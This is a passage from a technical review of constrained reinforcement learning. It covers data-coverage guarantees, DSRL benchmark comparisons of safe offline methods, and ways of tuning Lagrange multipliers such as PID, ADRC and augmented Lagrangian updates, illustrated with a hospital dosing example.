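$$\frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt K}+2(1+\rho)\sqrt{D}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{allowance at step }h]$$

where D is the number of objectives, H is the length of an episode, and ρ is at least 2 and grows as the constraint becomes harder to satisfy with room to spare. The amount by which the policy exceeds its constraint is at most 2/ρ times the same expression. The first term vanishes with more computation. The second depends only on the data, and the average in it runs over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy π* visits. The log can therefore be silent about bad policies without weakening the guarantee.

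With one reward and one cost, the theorem's second term allows an excess of at least 5.6 times the total allowance along the optimal policy's path. If the allowance is 0.1 per hour over a 24-hour stay, the theorem permits more than 13 dangerous hours above the budget. Nobody can calculate the term for a real ward, because that requires knowing the optimal policy. For both reasons, the pessimistic total is more useful to a hospital than the theorem.

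### What the log has to cover

Offline guarantees must depend to some extent on what the log covers. Two wards could have identical logs that don't contain a certain dose, even though the dose is harmless in one ward and makes all 24 hours of the stay dangerous in the other. An algorithm that sees only the log must treat both wards alike. If it gives the dose in a share p of stays, the expected cost in the second ward is at least 24p, so it can guarantee staying within a budget of 2 only if p is at most 1/12. A larger log doesn't help if it still lacks the dose. Wu and colleagues prove a related result about performance on the main objective. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a log on which the expected loss is at least proportional to a measure of uncertainty along the optimal policy's path.

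Theorists can reduce the range of policies that the log must cover. The guarantee of Le, Voloshin and Yue requires good coverage of every policy the algorithm might consider. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, still require coverage of every candidate policy, but they measure the mismatch between the log and each policy by its average size instead of its maximum. They also drop the assumption that a Bellman update of any critic in the chosen class gives another critic in that class.

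Ko and colleagues explain why primal-dual training makes the data coverage assumption hard to relax. To update λ, the algorithm must estimate the cost of each policy it passes through, and some of those policies visit states and actions for which the log has little data. Without a budget, an algorithm can assign a pessimistic value to a poorly covered policy and reject it.

Working with visits avoids the problem. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, search only among visit distributions whose ratio to the log stays below a limit. Their method, DPDL, needs coverage of a single optimal policy, a condition known as *single-policy concentrability*. If C* is the largest ratio between that policy's visits and the log's, the number of transitions that any algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

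$$\frac{C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\,\epsilon^{2}}$$

and to the number of states, if there are few constraints. Halving the error ε takes four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a thousand times as much for the same ε. DPDL comes within a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) of this minimum, but it applies only to finite sets of states and actions.

Ko and colleagues extend single-policy coverage to general function classes with an algorithm called PDOCRL. It optimises the policy directly alongside the ratios, so it needs no separate extraction step. But the critic class must represent the value of every candidate policy, and the user must know an upper bound on C*.

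| Method | What the log must cover | Guarantee on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Le, Voloshin and Yue | Every policy, by the largest ratio | Bounded excess |
| PDCA (Hong and colleagues) | Every candidate policy, by an average ratio | Small excess, or none with a stricter target |
| PEDI (Wu and colleagues) | No minimum | Excess bounded by uncertainty along the optimal policy's path |
| DPDL (Chen and colleagues) | One optimal policy | No excess, if there is slack |
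| PDOCRL (Ko and colleagues) | One optimal policy | Excess shrinks as 1/√n |

Assuming that the data cover the optimal policy is much weaker than assuming that they cover every policy, but it is hard to check. The hospital does not yet know the optimal policy, and its physicians may never have practised anything like it.

### The price of a margin

Methods that guarantee zero excess do so by training against a stricter budget than the real one. Chen and colleagues show that tightening the budget by a margin m reduces the reward by at most an amount proportional to m/φ, where φ measures how far below the limit some policy can stay. In the two-policy example, each unit of margin reduces the return by 0.3, which is the value of λ*.

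A loose upper bound has the same effect as a margin. Suppose the log contains so little data that the bound adds 5 to every policy's estimated cost. With a budget of 20, the best return among policies that can be shown to comply falls from 10 to 8.5. With a budget of 5, only B passes, and the return is 4 instead of 5.5. With a budget of 4, no policy passes, although B's true cost is zero. The multiplier would then keep rising until it reached its cap, and there would be no assurance that the final policy complied.

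Pessimism about reward can add to the loss. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), which concerns robots that learn online, points out that taking the worse estimate of reward and of safety separately can be too cautious when the two errors are correlated. Its method keeps the full margin on safety and uses the correlation to reduce the margin on reward. Whether this would work as well on a fixed log is an open question.

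Budgets near zero are the hardest to certify. Suppose the log needs no reweighting because physicians already followed policy B, and none of its N stays includes a dangerous hour. At 95% confidence, the true share of stays with danger could still be as high as about 3/N. Each of those stays could have up to 24 dangerous hours, so the upper bound on expected cost is about 72/N. Thirty-six stays are enough to certify a budget of 2, but a budget of 0.01 takes 7,200, and no number of stays can certify a budget of zero this way. Chen and colleagues also find that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero excess without Slater's condition, which cannot hold when the budget is zero.

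## Benchmark results, with and without multipliers

Proofs about these methods assume conditions that real logged data rarely meets, and practical implementations often take shortcuts that the proofs do not cover. Most evidence on how well the methods stay within a budget therefore comes from simulators, where anyone can run the trained policy and measure its cost. A common benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023.

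### Where the DSRL data comes from

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety Gymnasium has 21 of them. In 16, a simple robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles, and in the other five, a walking or swimming robot moves under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym has eight Run and Circle tasks, which Chemingui and colleagues used to test O3SRL. MetaDrive has nine driving tasks.

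The logs contain over 75,000 trajectories, all generated by policies that Liu and colleagues trained online with several safe learning algorithms, varying the cost budget during training. None come from a person or a working machine. Liu and colleagues then plotted each trajectory by total reward and total cost and thinned out the crowded regions. The resulting data cover the range from cautious to reckless behavior fairly evenly, whereas a hospital's records would cluster around its usual practice. Several of the algorithms were themselves Lagrangian methods, working online with measured costs.

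Liu and colleagues used cost budgets of 10, 20 and 40 in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium. Most methods need retraining for each budget. The team trained three policies per budget from different random seeds and ran each policy for twenty episodes, so each published score averages 180 episodes across the three budgets. A method counts as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is below 1.

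That average can hide a violation. A policy that costs 17 per episode at each of the three lower budgets has normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43. These average 0.99, so the policy would be listed as safe in the table, although it exceeds the tightest budget by 70%.

### The scores of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

The main table of the 2023 version covered 23 of the 38 tasks. BCQ-Lag's average cost was 2.88 times the budget on the Safety Gymnasium tasks and 3.70 times on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. BEAR-Lag was safe on the driving tasks, with a cost of 0.30, but it earned almost no reward there (0.01).

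Liu and colleagues' journal version, published in July 2024, has all 38 tasks in its main table. BCQ-Lag's averages become 3.29 and 3.11, and BEAR-Lag's driving scores become 0.39 for cost and 0.02 for reward. An appendix to the first version already had the same averages. BCQ-Lag's BulletSafetyGym average fell because the full set adds three tasks, including CarRun, where its cost was 0.15.

The table below gives average reward, then average cost, for each simulator. The second column shows the number of tasks on which a method's average cost was below the budget. BC-All and BC-Safe use *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the logged actions. BC-All trains on the whole log, and BC-Safe trains only on the trajectories within the budget.

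| Method | Safe tasks (of 38) | Safety Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
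| CDT | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

BCQ-Lag was hardly safer than BC-All, which has no cost budget. It earned more reward than BC-All in every simulator at about the same cost, as one would expect of an ordinary offline learner with no multiplier. BEAR-Lag was safe on fourteen tasks, but these include all nine driving tasks, where its reward never exceeded 0.11, and AntVelocity, where its reward was −1.01. By comparison, copying only the safe trajectories worked on 31 tasks.

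On the running robot HalfCheetah, BCQ-Lag exceeded the budget even though meeting it required giving up little reward. BCQ-Lag had a reward of 1.05 and a cost of 18 times the budget, while CDT had a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 0.01. Since giving up a twentieth of the reward removes nearly all of the cost, even a small multiplier should have been enough. The log also contained enough good examples for BC-Safe to reach a reward of 0.88 within the budget by copying them.

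Some of the other results fit Liu and colleagues' diagnosis of errors in estimated cost. Costs generally fell as the log grew, and BCQ-Lag was among the methods that depended most on log size. The Circle tasks are almost identical in BulletSafetyGym and Safety Gymnasium, but episodes are longer in Safety Gymnasium, so estimation errors can build up over more steps. With the car, BCQ-Lag's cost was 1.89 times the budget in BulletSafetyGym and 5.25 and 6.58 times the budget in the two Safety Gymnasium versions, even though the budgets there were twice as large.

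The diagnosis is still an inference, because the tables contain only the cost measured in the simulator. Reporting the critic's predicted cost and the final λ as well would test it. The critic was wrong if it predicted a cost within the budget and the true cost was three times higher. If the predicted cost was also over budget, that would point to the multiplier or the policy update.

### Meeting a budget without learning a multiplier

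The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which takes the desired return and cost as inputs, needs only one trained model for all three budgets. It was safe on 21 of the 38 tasks, and its misses were usually small, with an average cost of 1.06 times the budget in Safety Gymnasium and 1.04 times in BulletSafetyGym. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for it on every task and found that it performed worse where outcomes were more random, as in Safety Gymnasium. This is a natural weakness of a method conditioned on a target return and cost, because a logged trajectory may have had a low cost through luck.

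*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, a method that trades off reward against cost while the policy is running. CAPS trains one policy for reward alone, one for low cost alone, and optionally several in between that maximise Q_R − λQ_C for different fixed values of λ. At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS discards any action whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, exceeds the budget, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the proposed action with the lowest predicted cost.

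Suppose a patient on the ward has a budget of two dangerous hours and has already had one. Three policies propose doses with predicted further costs of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4 hours. The third is predicted to exceed the budget, so CAPS gives whichever of the other two doses has the higher predicted reward. A patient who has used up the budget gets the most cautious dose, however well other patients have done, so the rule is stricter than a limit on the average cost across patients.

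CAPS predicts cost by assuming that the low-cost policy takes over after the current step. Training that policy already produces the critic needed for this prediction, so CAPS avoids evaluating its other policies offline, which Chemingui and colleagues consider unreliable. Their safety guarantee requires this critic to be accurate, and hospital staff would also have to record costs as they occur. The version built on implicit Q-learning was safe on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks and had the highest reward on 18 of those 34. A version with only the two extreme policies, and therefore no λ, was competitive.

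FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to avoid violations altogether rather than keep cost within a budget. It looks for states from which the policy can avoid all violations and uses a diffusion model to choose actions that keep it in those states. In principle its cost is zero, which satisfies any budget but uses none of it. In practice its cost can be much higher. Chemingui and colleagues, in their later work on O3SRL, ran FISOR on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 10. It was safe on four, but its cost was 15 and 18 times the budget on the two tasks where a point robot drives in circles.

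CCAC, a 2025 method by Guo and colleagues, gives its critics and policy the budget as an extra input, so that they learn how the best action changes with the budget. It was safe on four of the same seven tasks, but one of those was AntVelocity, where its reward was −1.01.

### A budget of five

In October 2025, Chemingui and colleagues compared O3SRL with eight other methods on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. They set the budget at 5, half the tightest budget that Liu and colleagues had used in that simulator, and again trained three policies per task and ran each for twenty episodes. Averaging their results over the eight tasks gives:

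| Method | Safe tasks (of 8) | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CAPS | 6 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| FISOR | 6 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| CPQ | 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| CCAC | 4 | 0.59 | 6.59 |
| CDT | 2 | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| BC-Safe | 1 | 0.46 | 2.03 |
| COptiDICE | 1 | 0.55 | 8.80 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 | 0.46 | 14.54 |

BEAR-Lag was safe only on AntRun, where its reward was 0.02. On the other tasks, its cost was 7 to 30 times the budget. O3SRL was safe on all eight tasks. Among the safe methods on each task, it ranked first in reward on two tasks, second on five and third on CarRun.

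The count of safe tasks doesn't distinguish small budget violations from large ones. BC-Safe was safe on six tasks at the original budgets but on one at a budget of five. In five of its seven failures at that budget, its cost was between 1.15 and 1.62 times the budget, or about six to eight units.

Averaging over runs can also hide an unsafe policy. O3SRL counts as safe on DroneRun, although one of its three policies there had a cost of about twice the budget. On the other tasks, the spread between runs is small enough that every policy was within budget. O3SRL therefore produced 23 safe policies out of 24, which is still a very good record, but someone who trained only one policy for DroneRun might have deployed the unsafe one.

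O3SRL's lead was narrower in Safety Gymnasium. With a budget of 10, O3SRL was safe on six of the seven tasks and CAPS on five. O3SRL exceeded the budget by 31% on the first point-robot Circle task, and its reward on AntVelocity was 0.45, about half that of CAPS and FISOR.

### Policies that ignored their budgets

BEAR-Lag's average of almost fifteen times the budget looks far worse than its 3.80 in DSRL, but most of the difference comes from dividing by a smaller number. If a method's cost were the same at budgets of 10, 20 and 40, its DSRL score would be that cost multiplied by 0.058, the average of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40. Dividing the DSRL score by 0.058 therefore gives an implied cost per episode, and one can compare it with the cost that Chemingui and colleagues measured at a budget of 5. In each cell below, the implied cost comes first:

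| Task | BEAR-Lag | COptiDICE | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 53, 55 | 45, 47 | 18, 10 |
| CarCircle | 37, 37 | 54, 54 | 16, 8 |
| DroneCircle | 63, 77 | 17, 18 | 17, 6 |
| AntCircle | 94, 95 | 86, 87 | 31, 33 |

CDT's cost fell with the budget on three of the four tasks. The costs of BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE, which both learn a multiplier, did not fall on any of them. Their rewards barely changed either. BEAR-Lag's were 0.86 and 0.85 on BallCircle, and 0.74 and 0.73 on CarCircle. COptiDICE shows the same pattern on the Run tasks, where BEAR-Lag's results are more erratic. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it suggests that both methods learned much the same policy regardless of the budget.

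If the critic predicted half the true cost everywhere, the true cost would be about twice the budget, so a tighter budget would still lower it. A cost that stays the same at every budget is instead consistent with a predicted cost below even the smallest budget, which would let λ fall to zero. BEAR-Lag's results on DroneCircle look like this. Its reward was 0.84 and its cost 77, compared with 0.90 and 91 for O3SRL's offline learner with λ fixed at zero. The cost would also stay the same if the multiplier rose but had no effect on the policy, and only the training records could show which happened.

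### Seeds, tuning and other people's baselines

Three training runs are too few to estimate reliably how often a method fails. Even if all three policies are safe, the true share of unsafe policies the method produces could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Twenty test episodes can also miss rare harm. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of incurring a cost of 200 in each episode and otherwise incurs none. Its expected cost is 10, twice a budget of 5, but there is a 36% chance that all twenty episodes are harmless and the measured cost is zero.

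Liu and colleagues state that they chose the settings behind these scores partly by running policies in the simulator, because they wanted to find the most that each algorithm could do. They first tuned the ordinary learning settings without a budget, then the safety settings, such as the penalty coefficients of the Lagrangian methods, at a budget of 40, and finally the settings specific to each algorithm. A hospital with only a log couldn't tune this way. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag therefore failed under conditions more favourable than those they were designed for, which makes their poor results more convincing.

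Tuning makes the comparison at a budget of 5 less even, however. Chemingui and colleagues chose O3SRL's cap on λ after seeing results at that budget. They used the DSRL implementations of the older methods, and if they also kept the DSRL settings, BEAR-Lag ran with a penalty tuned for a budget of 40. Retuning might have helped BEAR-Lag, but a method that needs retuning for each budget would be a poor choice offline.

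Researchers also have little incentive to get the best out of a competitor's method, and new methods tend to do well in the papers that introduce them. It is some reassurance that the COptiDICE results agree closely between the two papers, and that CAPS shares four authors with O3SRL, so its results are unlikely to suffer from neglect. However, the O3SRL paper is inconsistent about CAPS's reward on BallCircle. The text gives 0.23, less than half of O3SRL's, while the table gives 0.33 against 0.62. LexiSafe also has a perfect record, but on different tasks from O3SRL, so the two can't be compared. A normalised cost of 0.9 also means eight times as much harm at a budget of 40 as at a budget of 5.

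The benchmark tasks are also limited in that each has a single cost and plentiful data on safe behaviour, and most involve simple simulated machines. Results were less encouraging when Liu and colleagues deleted the trajectories that combined high reward with low cost, so that the best remaining rewards came from risky behaviour. The learned policies in BulletSafetyGym then usually earned higher rewards but incurred higher costs. The ward's log might well resemble this reduced data if the physicians who controlled glucose most tightly also caused the most crashes.

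### Is the usual update the weak part?

Chemingui and colleagues describe O3SRL's iterative no-regret approach as more robust than direct Lagrangian optimisation. O3SRL's results may seem to support a similar conclusion, that penalising cost with a multiplier is sound and only the usual way of setting the multiplier is at fault.

Their table can't establish it, because O3SRL differs from BEAR-Lag in more than the update. O3SRL uses a different offline learner, TD3+BC, and trains its critics on the penalised reward r − λc, whereas BEAR-Lag has a separate cost critic. Training on the penalised reward may matter a good deal, because TD3 learns from the lower of two critics' predictions, and that pessimism then applies to cost as well. O3SRL also picks λ at random from a few fixed values, so a cost critic that underestimates cost can't drive λ to zero.

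The results with a fixed λ suggest that the bandit contributes little to O3SRL's performance. On DroneCircle at a budget of 5, the best fixed value did about as well as O3SRL. CAPS also does well with fixed weights, or with none. On these logs, a competent offline learner seems to produce safe policies if the penalty on cost is large enough, however that penalty is chosen.

Finding a multiplier large enough to keep the policy within budget is also easier than finding the right one. Averaged over the eight tasks, O3SRL used only 16% of its budget. Where the budget restricts the policy, an exact solution would use all of it, so O3SRL's results are better evidence that it avoids harm than that it solves the constrained problem. The best-supported conclusion is that, as implemented in DSRL, multipliers adjusted using a learned cost estimate did not keep policies within budget. On several tasks,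 the budget seems to have had no influence.

Two more experiments would show how much of this is due to the λ update. One would train TD3+BC on the penalised reward but adjust λ in the usual way, from a cost critic. The other would train BEAR with the bandit adjusting λ. If the first stayed within budget and the second did not, the cause would be the learner, and the standard update would be worth trying again.

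## Why the multiplier is hard to tune

If the standard λ update is unreliable, one could fix λ instead. Paternain and colleagues warn that finding the right value "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice matters in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO, a standard online algorithm, with about 25 fixed values of λ on each of four simulated tasks, in which a robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. They ran each value ten times, with a cost limit of 25.

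The λ at which cost met the limit varied from task to task, and there was no clear rule in the results for predicting it. Values above it lowered the return. Return rose almost linearly with cost, which may explain some of the sensitivity to λ, because the best policy then jumps from high to low cost as λ rises past the slope of the line.

The automatic update matched the best fixed λ on the circle and goal tasks and beat it on the other two, although training on the pushing task had not fully converged. Spoor and colleagues attribute the update's success to λ starting near zero, which let the robot learn to earn reward before it learned to respect the limit. But the update has several settings of its own, and a poor choice of any of them can spoil the result.

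### Start, step, cap, frequency and scale

If the multiplier λ starts near zero, cost climbs well above the budget before λ grows large enough to bring it down. If training stops before then, the final policy will exceed the budget. If λ starts too high, the cost penalty outweighs reward, and λ can take a long time to come down. Cost can't fall below zero, so each update lowers λ by at most ηκ, the step size times the budget. Increases have no such limit, because cost can exceed the budget by any amount.

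An overshoot in λ lasts longer when the budget is tight. In the earlier example, policy A returns 10 at a cost of 20, policy B returns 4 at no cost, the budget is 5 and λ* is 0.3. With η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 after a round of A and falls by 0.05 after a round of B. If the budget is 0.1 instead, one round of A raises λ by about 0.2, and it takes 199 rounds of B to undo the increase. If the budget is zero, λ can never fall.

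The step size η involves a similar trade-off. Stooke and colleagues varied it over several orders of magnitude on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. With small steps, the cost incurred by a four-legged robot swung widely and slowly around the limit. Larger steps made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but also lowered the return. At η = 0.1, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes, so the robot had few updates to learn about reward.

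A cap on λ limits the damage from a runaway multiplier, but a cap below λ* makes the budget unenforceable, and a very high cap gives little protection. If a faulty cost estimate drives λ up to 100, then with κ = 5 and η = 0.01, λ needs almost 2,000 updates at zero cost to return to 0.3. Large values of λ also cause large, destabilising changes to the policy, so Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, the policy update is no larger than usual, but reward has only 1% of the weight.

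How often to update λ is a separate choice. If λ changes faster than the policy can respond, it keeps rising over violations that the policy is already correcting. If it changes too rarely, the policy moves far towards the best response to an outdated λ, as O3SRL's did with 100 gradient steps between draws of λ. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues note that many policies may then violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

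All these settings depend on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by 10, so the starting value, step size and cap must also be ten times larger. Changing the unit of cost affects the step size even more. If the ward records dangerous minutes instead of hours, λ* becomes 60 times smaller and every excess over the budget becomes 60 times larger, so the step size must be 3,600 times smaller to produce the same training run.

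Stooke and colleagues remove the dependence on reward units by rescaling the cost gradient. They multiply it by

$$\beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}$$

so that reward and cost pull on the policy equally hard when λ = 1. When the best policy spends its whole budget, ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C at the optimum. The ratio β then equals the original λ*, and the correct value of the rescaled multiplier is 1. On a task with a point robot, they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the rescaling, training differed dramatically between the three, but with it the runs were nearly identical.

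Rescaling solves only part of the problem with cost units, because the λ step still uses the raw excess. Switching to minutes would still make λ move 60 times faster. Dividing the excess by κ would fix this. The ratio can also become very large when a policy hardly ever incurs cost, since ∇J_C is then close to zero. Spoor and colleagues did not rescale rewards, but they suggest that doing so might make the best λ vary less between tasks.

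### Why the ordinary update overshoots

Even with sensible settings, the ordinary update tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues explain this using control theory, which studies how to hold a quantity such as room temperature at a target. In their account, λ is the control, cost is the measured quantity and the budget is the target. The ordinary update is *integral control*, because λ is proportional to the sum of past excesses.

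In a simplified example, suppose the budget is 5, the cost is 9 and λ starts at its correct value of 0.3. Each round, λ changes by 0.01 times the cost's excess over the budget, and training then changes the cost by 10(0.3 − λ), so the cost stays constant when λ = 0.3 and falls when λ is higher. While the cost is over budget, λ rises, peaking at 0.43 when the cost gets down to 5 after about five rounds. Because λ is still above 0.3, the cost keeps falling to about 1. By then, λ has fallen back to about 0.3, and it keeps falling because the cost is under budget. The cost soon starts to rise again and returns to almost 9 by round 20.

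A *proportional* term, which responds to the current excess alone, damps this cycle. With a gain of 0.05 on that term, the same example gives:

| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, integral control | 9.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Cost, integral and proportional control | 9.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The proportional term raises λ sharply while the cost is far over budget and withdraws that increase as the cost comes down.

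For a constraint g(x) = 0 on the policy's parameters x, Stooke and colleagues describe training under the ordinary update with the equation of a spring with friction:

$$\ddot{x}+A\,\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x)=0$$

Here α is the step size for λ, and A is the friction, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If A is small, the swings die out slowly. A proportional term with strength b adds b∇g∇gᵀ to A. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add friction.

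Their full method is called PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. After each policy update k, it computes

$$\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-\kappa,\qquad I_k=\max(0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad D_k=\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\bigr)$$

$$\lambda_k=\max\bigl(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D D_k\bigr)$$

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D scale the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves the ordinary update, with K_I as its step size.

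The integral term is necessary. In the example, cost is steady only when λ = 0.3. A proportional term alone, with a gain of 0.05, could hold λ there only if cost stayed 6 units over budget. An integral term can keep λ at 0.3 when the excess is zero.

The derivative term responds to rising cost, even below the budget. If the cost rises from 2 to 4 with a budget of 5, the integral term still lowers λ, but a derivative gain of 0.05 adds 0.1 to λ. This slows the increase before the cost reaches the budget. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't impede the decrease.

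Damping works only if the policy changes gradually. If training jumps between A and B, the cost is always 20 or 0, so no controller can hold it at 5.

### How much PID control helps

In the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, proportional control damped most oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I, so the step size needs less tuning. On all four tasks where they varied K_I, it reduced the total violation during training whenever K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on a task where the four-legged robot presses buttons.

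Later studies found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL*, a 2022 paper that introduced a rival method of the same name, reports in its appendix no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car must reach goals, mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without it. On another task, Reacher, none of the Lagrangian algorithms converged.

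Spoor and colleagues also compared the two updates, with the derivative gain set to zero. The table gives the best return while within the limit, followed by the share of later training steps that violated it:

| Task | Ordinary update | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0, 44.7% | 47.8, 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8, 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.2, 24.4% | 4.2, 26.6% |
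| Push | 3.0, 20.8% | 3.6, 2.2% |

The multiplier was smoother with the proportional term, but violations didn't consistently decrease. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a drop-in replacement for the ordinary update.

However, their settings make it hard to attribute the result to the proportional term. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a step size of 0.035. If the software applies the formulas as printed, the integral part was 350 times slower than the ordinary update, and a violation of 25 units added only 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term. The comparison was therefore mostly between a fast and a slow integral update.

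That could also explain the failure on the goal task. Spoor and colleagues spaced the fixed values they tried there most closely between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that the right λ was in that range. At an excess of 25, the slow update would need about 1,600 steps to reach 4. The study still shows how easily a poor choice of gains can cancel the advantage of PID control, though Spoor and colleagues say they tested only one configuration.

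### ADRC and augmented Lagrangians

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make tuning easier with a controller called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It differs from PID control in two ways.

The first change is a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and approaches the budget smoothly. If the cost starts at 20 and is steady, the budget is 5 and the tightening rate is 0.1, the target is 16 after ten time units, 11 after twenty and 5.6 after fifty. Because λ doesn't have to remove the whole excess at once, it is less likely to overshoot.

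ADRC also has an *observer*, a running estimate of everything that affects the cost other than λ, such as noise and the policy's own learning. The controller adjusts λ to cancel this estimated disturbance. With e = J_C − r, the resulting formula is

$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,e+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot e+\omega k_p\!\int e\,dt-\ddot r$$

where ω sets how quickly the observer reacts, and k_p and k_d are gains. Apart from the last term, which vanishes as the target settles, this is PID control applied to e. The observer's contribution is to link the three gains through ω, which the program sets from recent cost measurements. Increasing ω strengthens all three terms.

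The method had the lowest violation rate during training in all eight combinations of four learning algorithms and two tasks, but the size of the improvement varied. With the algorithm TD3, the violation rate fell from 70% under PID to 41% on a task where a car pushes a box, but only from 73% to 71% on one where a racecar reaches goals. Some final policies also improved. For a swimming robot trained with the algorithm TRPO, the final policy's violation rate fell from 38% to 12% and its average reward rose from 29 to 36.

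Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in violation size and 67% in average cost. All three figures match a single row of their sensitivity test, in which the gain k_p was 0.01 and the violation rate was 20%, compared with 79% for the PID baseline. With k_p = 1, the violation rate was 70%, a reduction of only 12%. Every setting they tested beat the baseline, but the choice of gain made a large difference.

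An *augmented Lagrangian* changes the policy's objective instead of the controller. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. For a single budget, the policy then faces an effective price of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(J_C(\pi)-\kappa)\bigr)$$

per unit of cost, where ρ is the strength of the penalty. The price responds immediately to the current excess, much as it does with a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues compare the two and prefer proportional control, because the squared penalty also adds a curvature term that might reduce the friction.

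The squared penalty can also break the tie between A and B. Suppose the policy can mix them in any proportion, λ starts at 0, and ρ = 0.1. In the first round, the best mixture has a cost of 8, where the effective multiplier is 0.3. The update adds ρ times the excess cost to λ, raising it to 0.3. In the next round, the best mixture has a cost of exactly 5, so the method finds the constrained solution in two rounds.

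Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a stricter problem, in which every starting state must be safe. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and a neural network λ(x) supplies them. Updating the network by the usual gradient step is unstable, because a correction in one state also changes the multipliers of similar states. Their method, ALaM, instead computes the multiplier that each state ought to have,

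$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\bigr)$$

and trains the network to predict it by regression. F(x) is the predicted violation from state x. ALaM increases ρ, up to a cap, while violations remain too large, and updates the multiplier network less often than the policy.

ALaM outperformed other methods on both safety and return in its developers' experiments. The convergence proof assumes that return is concave in the policy and that violations are convex in it, which isn't generally true in reinforcement learning. The implementation uses a non-negative predicted cost for F, so the target multiplier can fall only through approximation errors. The zero-budget problem therefore recurs in each state separately. If the critic wrongly predicts danger in a state, that state's multiplier may stay too high even after the prediction is corrected.

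### Errors in cost and fixed penalties

These controllers all assume that the measured cost is roughly right. However, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that online learners reusing data from earlier policies can significantly underestimate cost and so break the limit. Their method raises its cost estimate where several critics disagree. It also adds an augmented Lagrangian penalty to keep the policy in a small region for longer, so that new data from that region can reduce the disagreement.

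Others avoid updating the multiplier altogether. *Certifiable Safe-RLHF* (2025), a proposal for training language models, uses a fixed penalty that applies only when cost exceeds the limit. For a single budget, a penalty of this type gives the objective

$$J_R(\pi)-\beta\,\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi)-\kappa\bigr)$$

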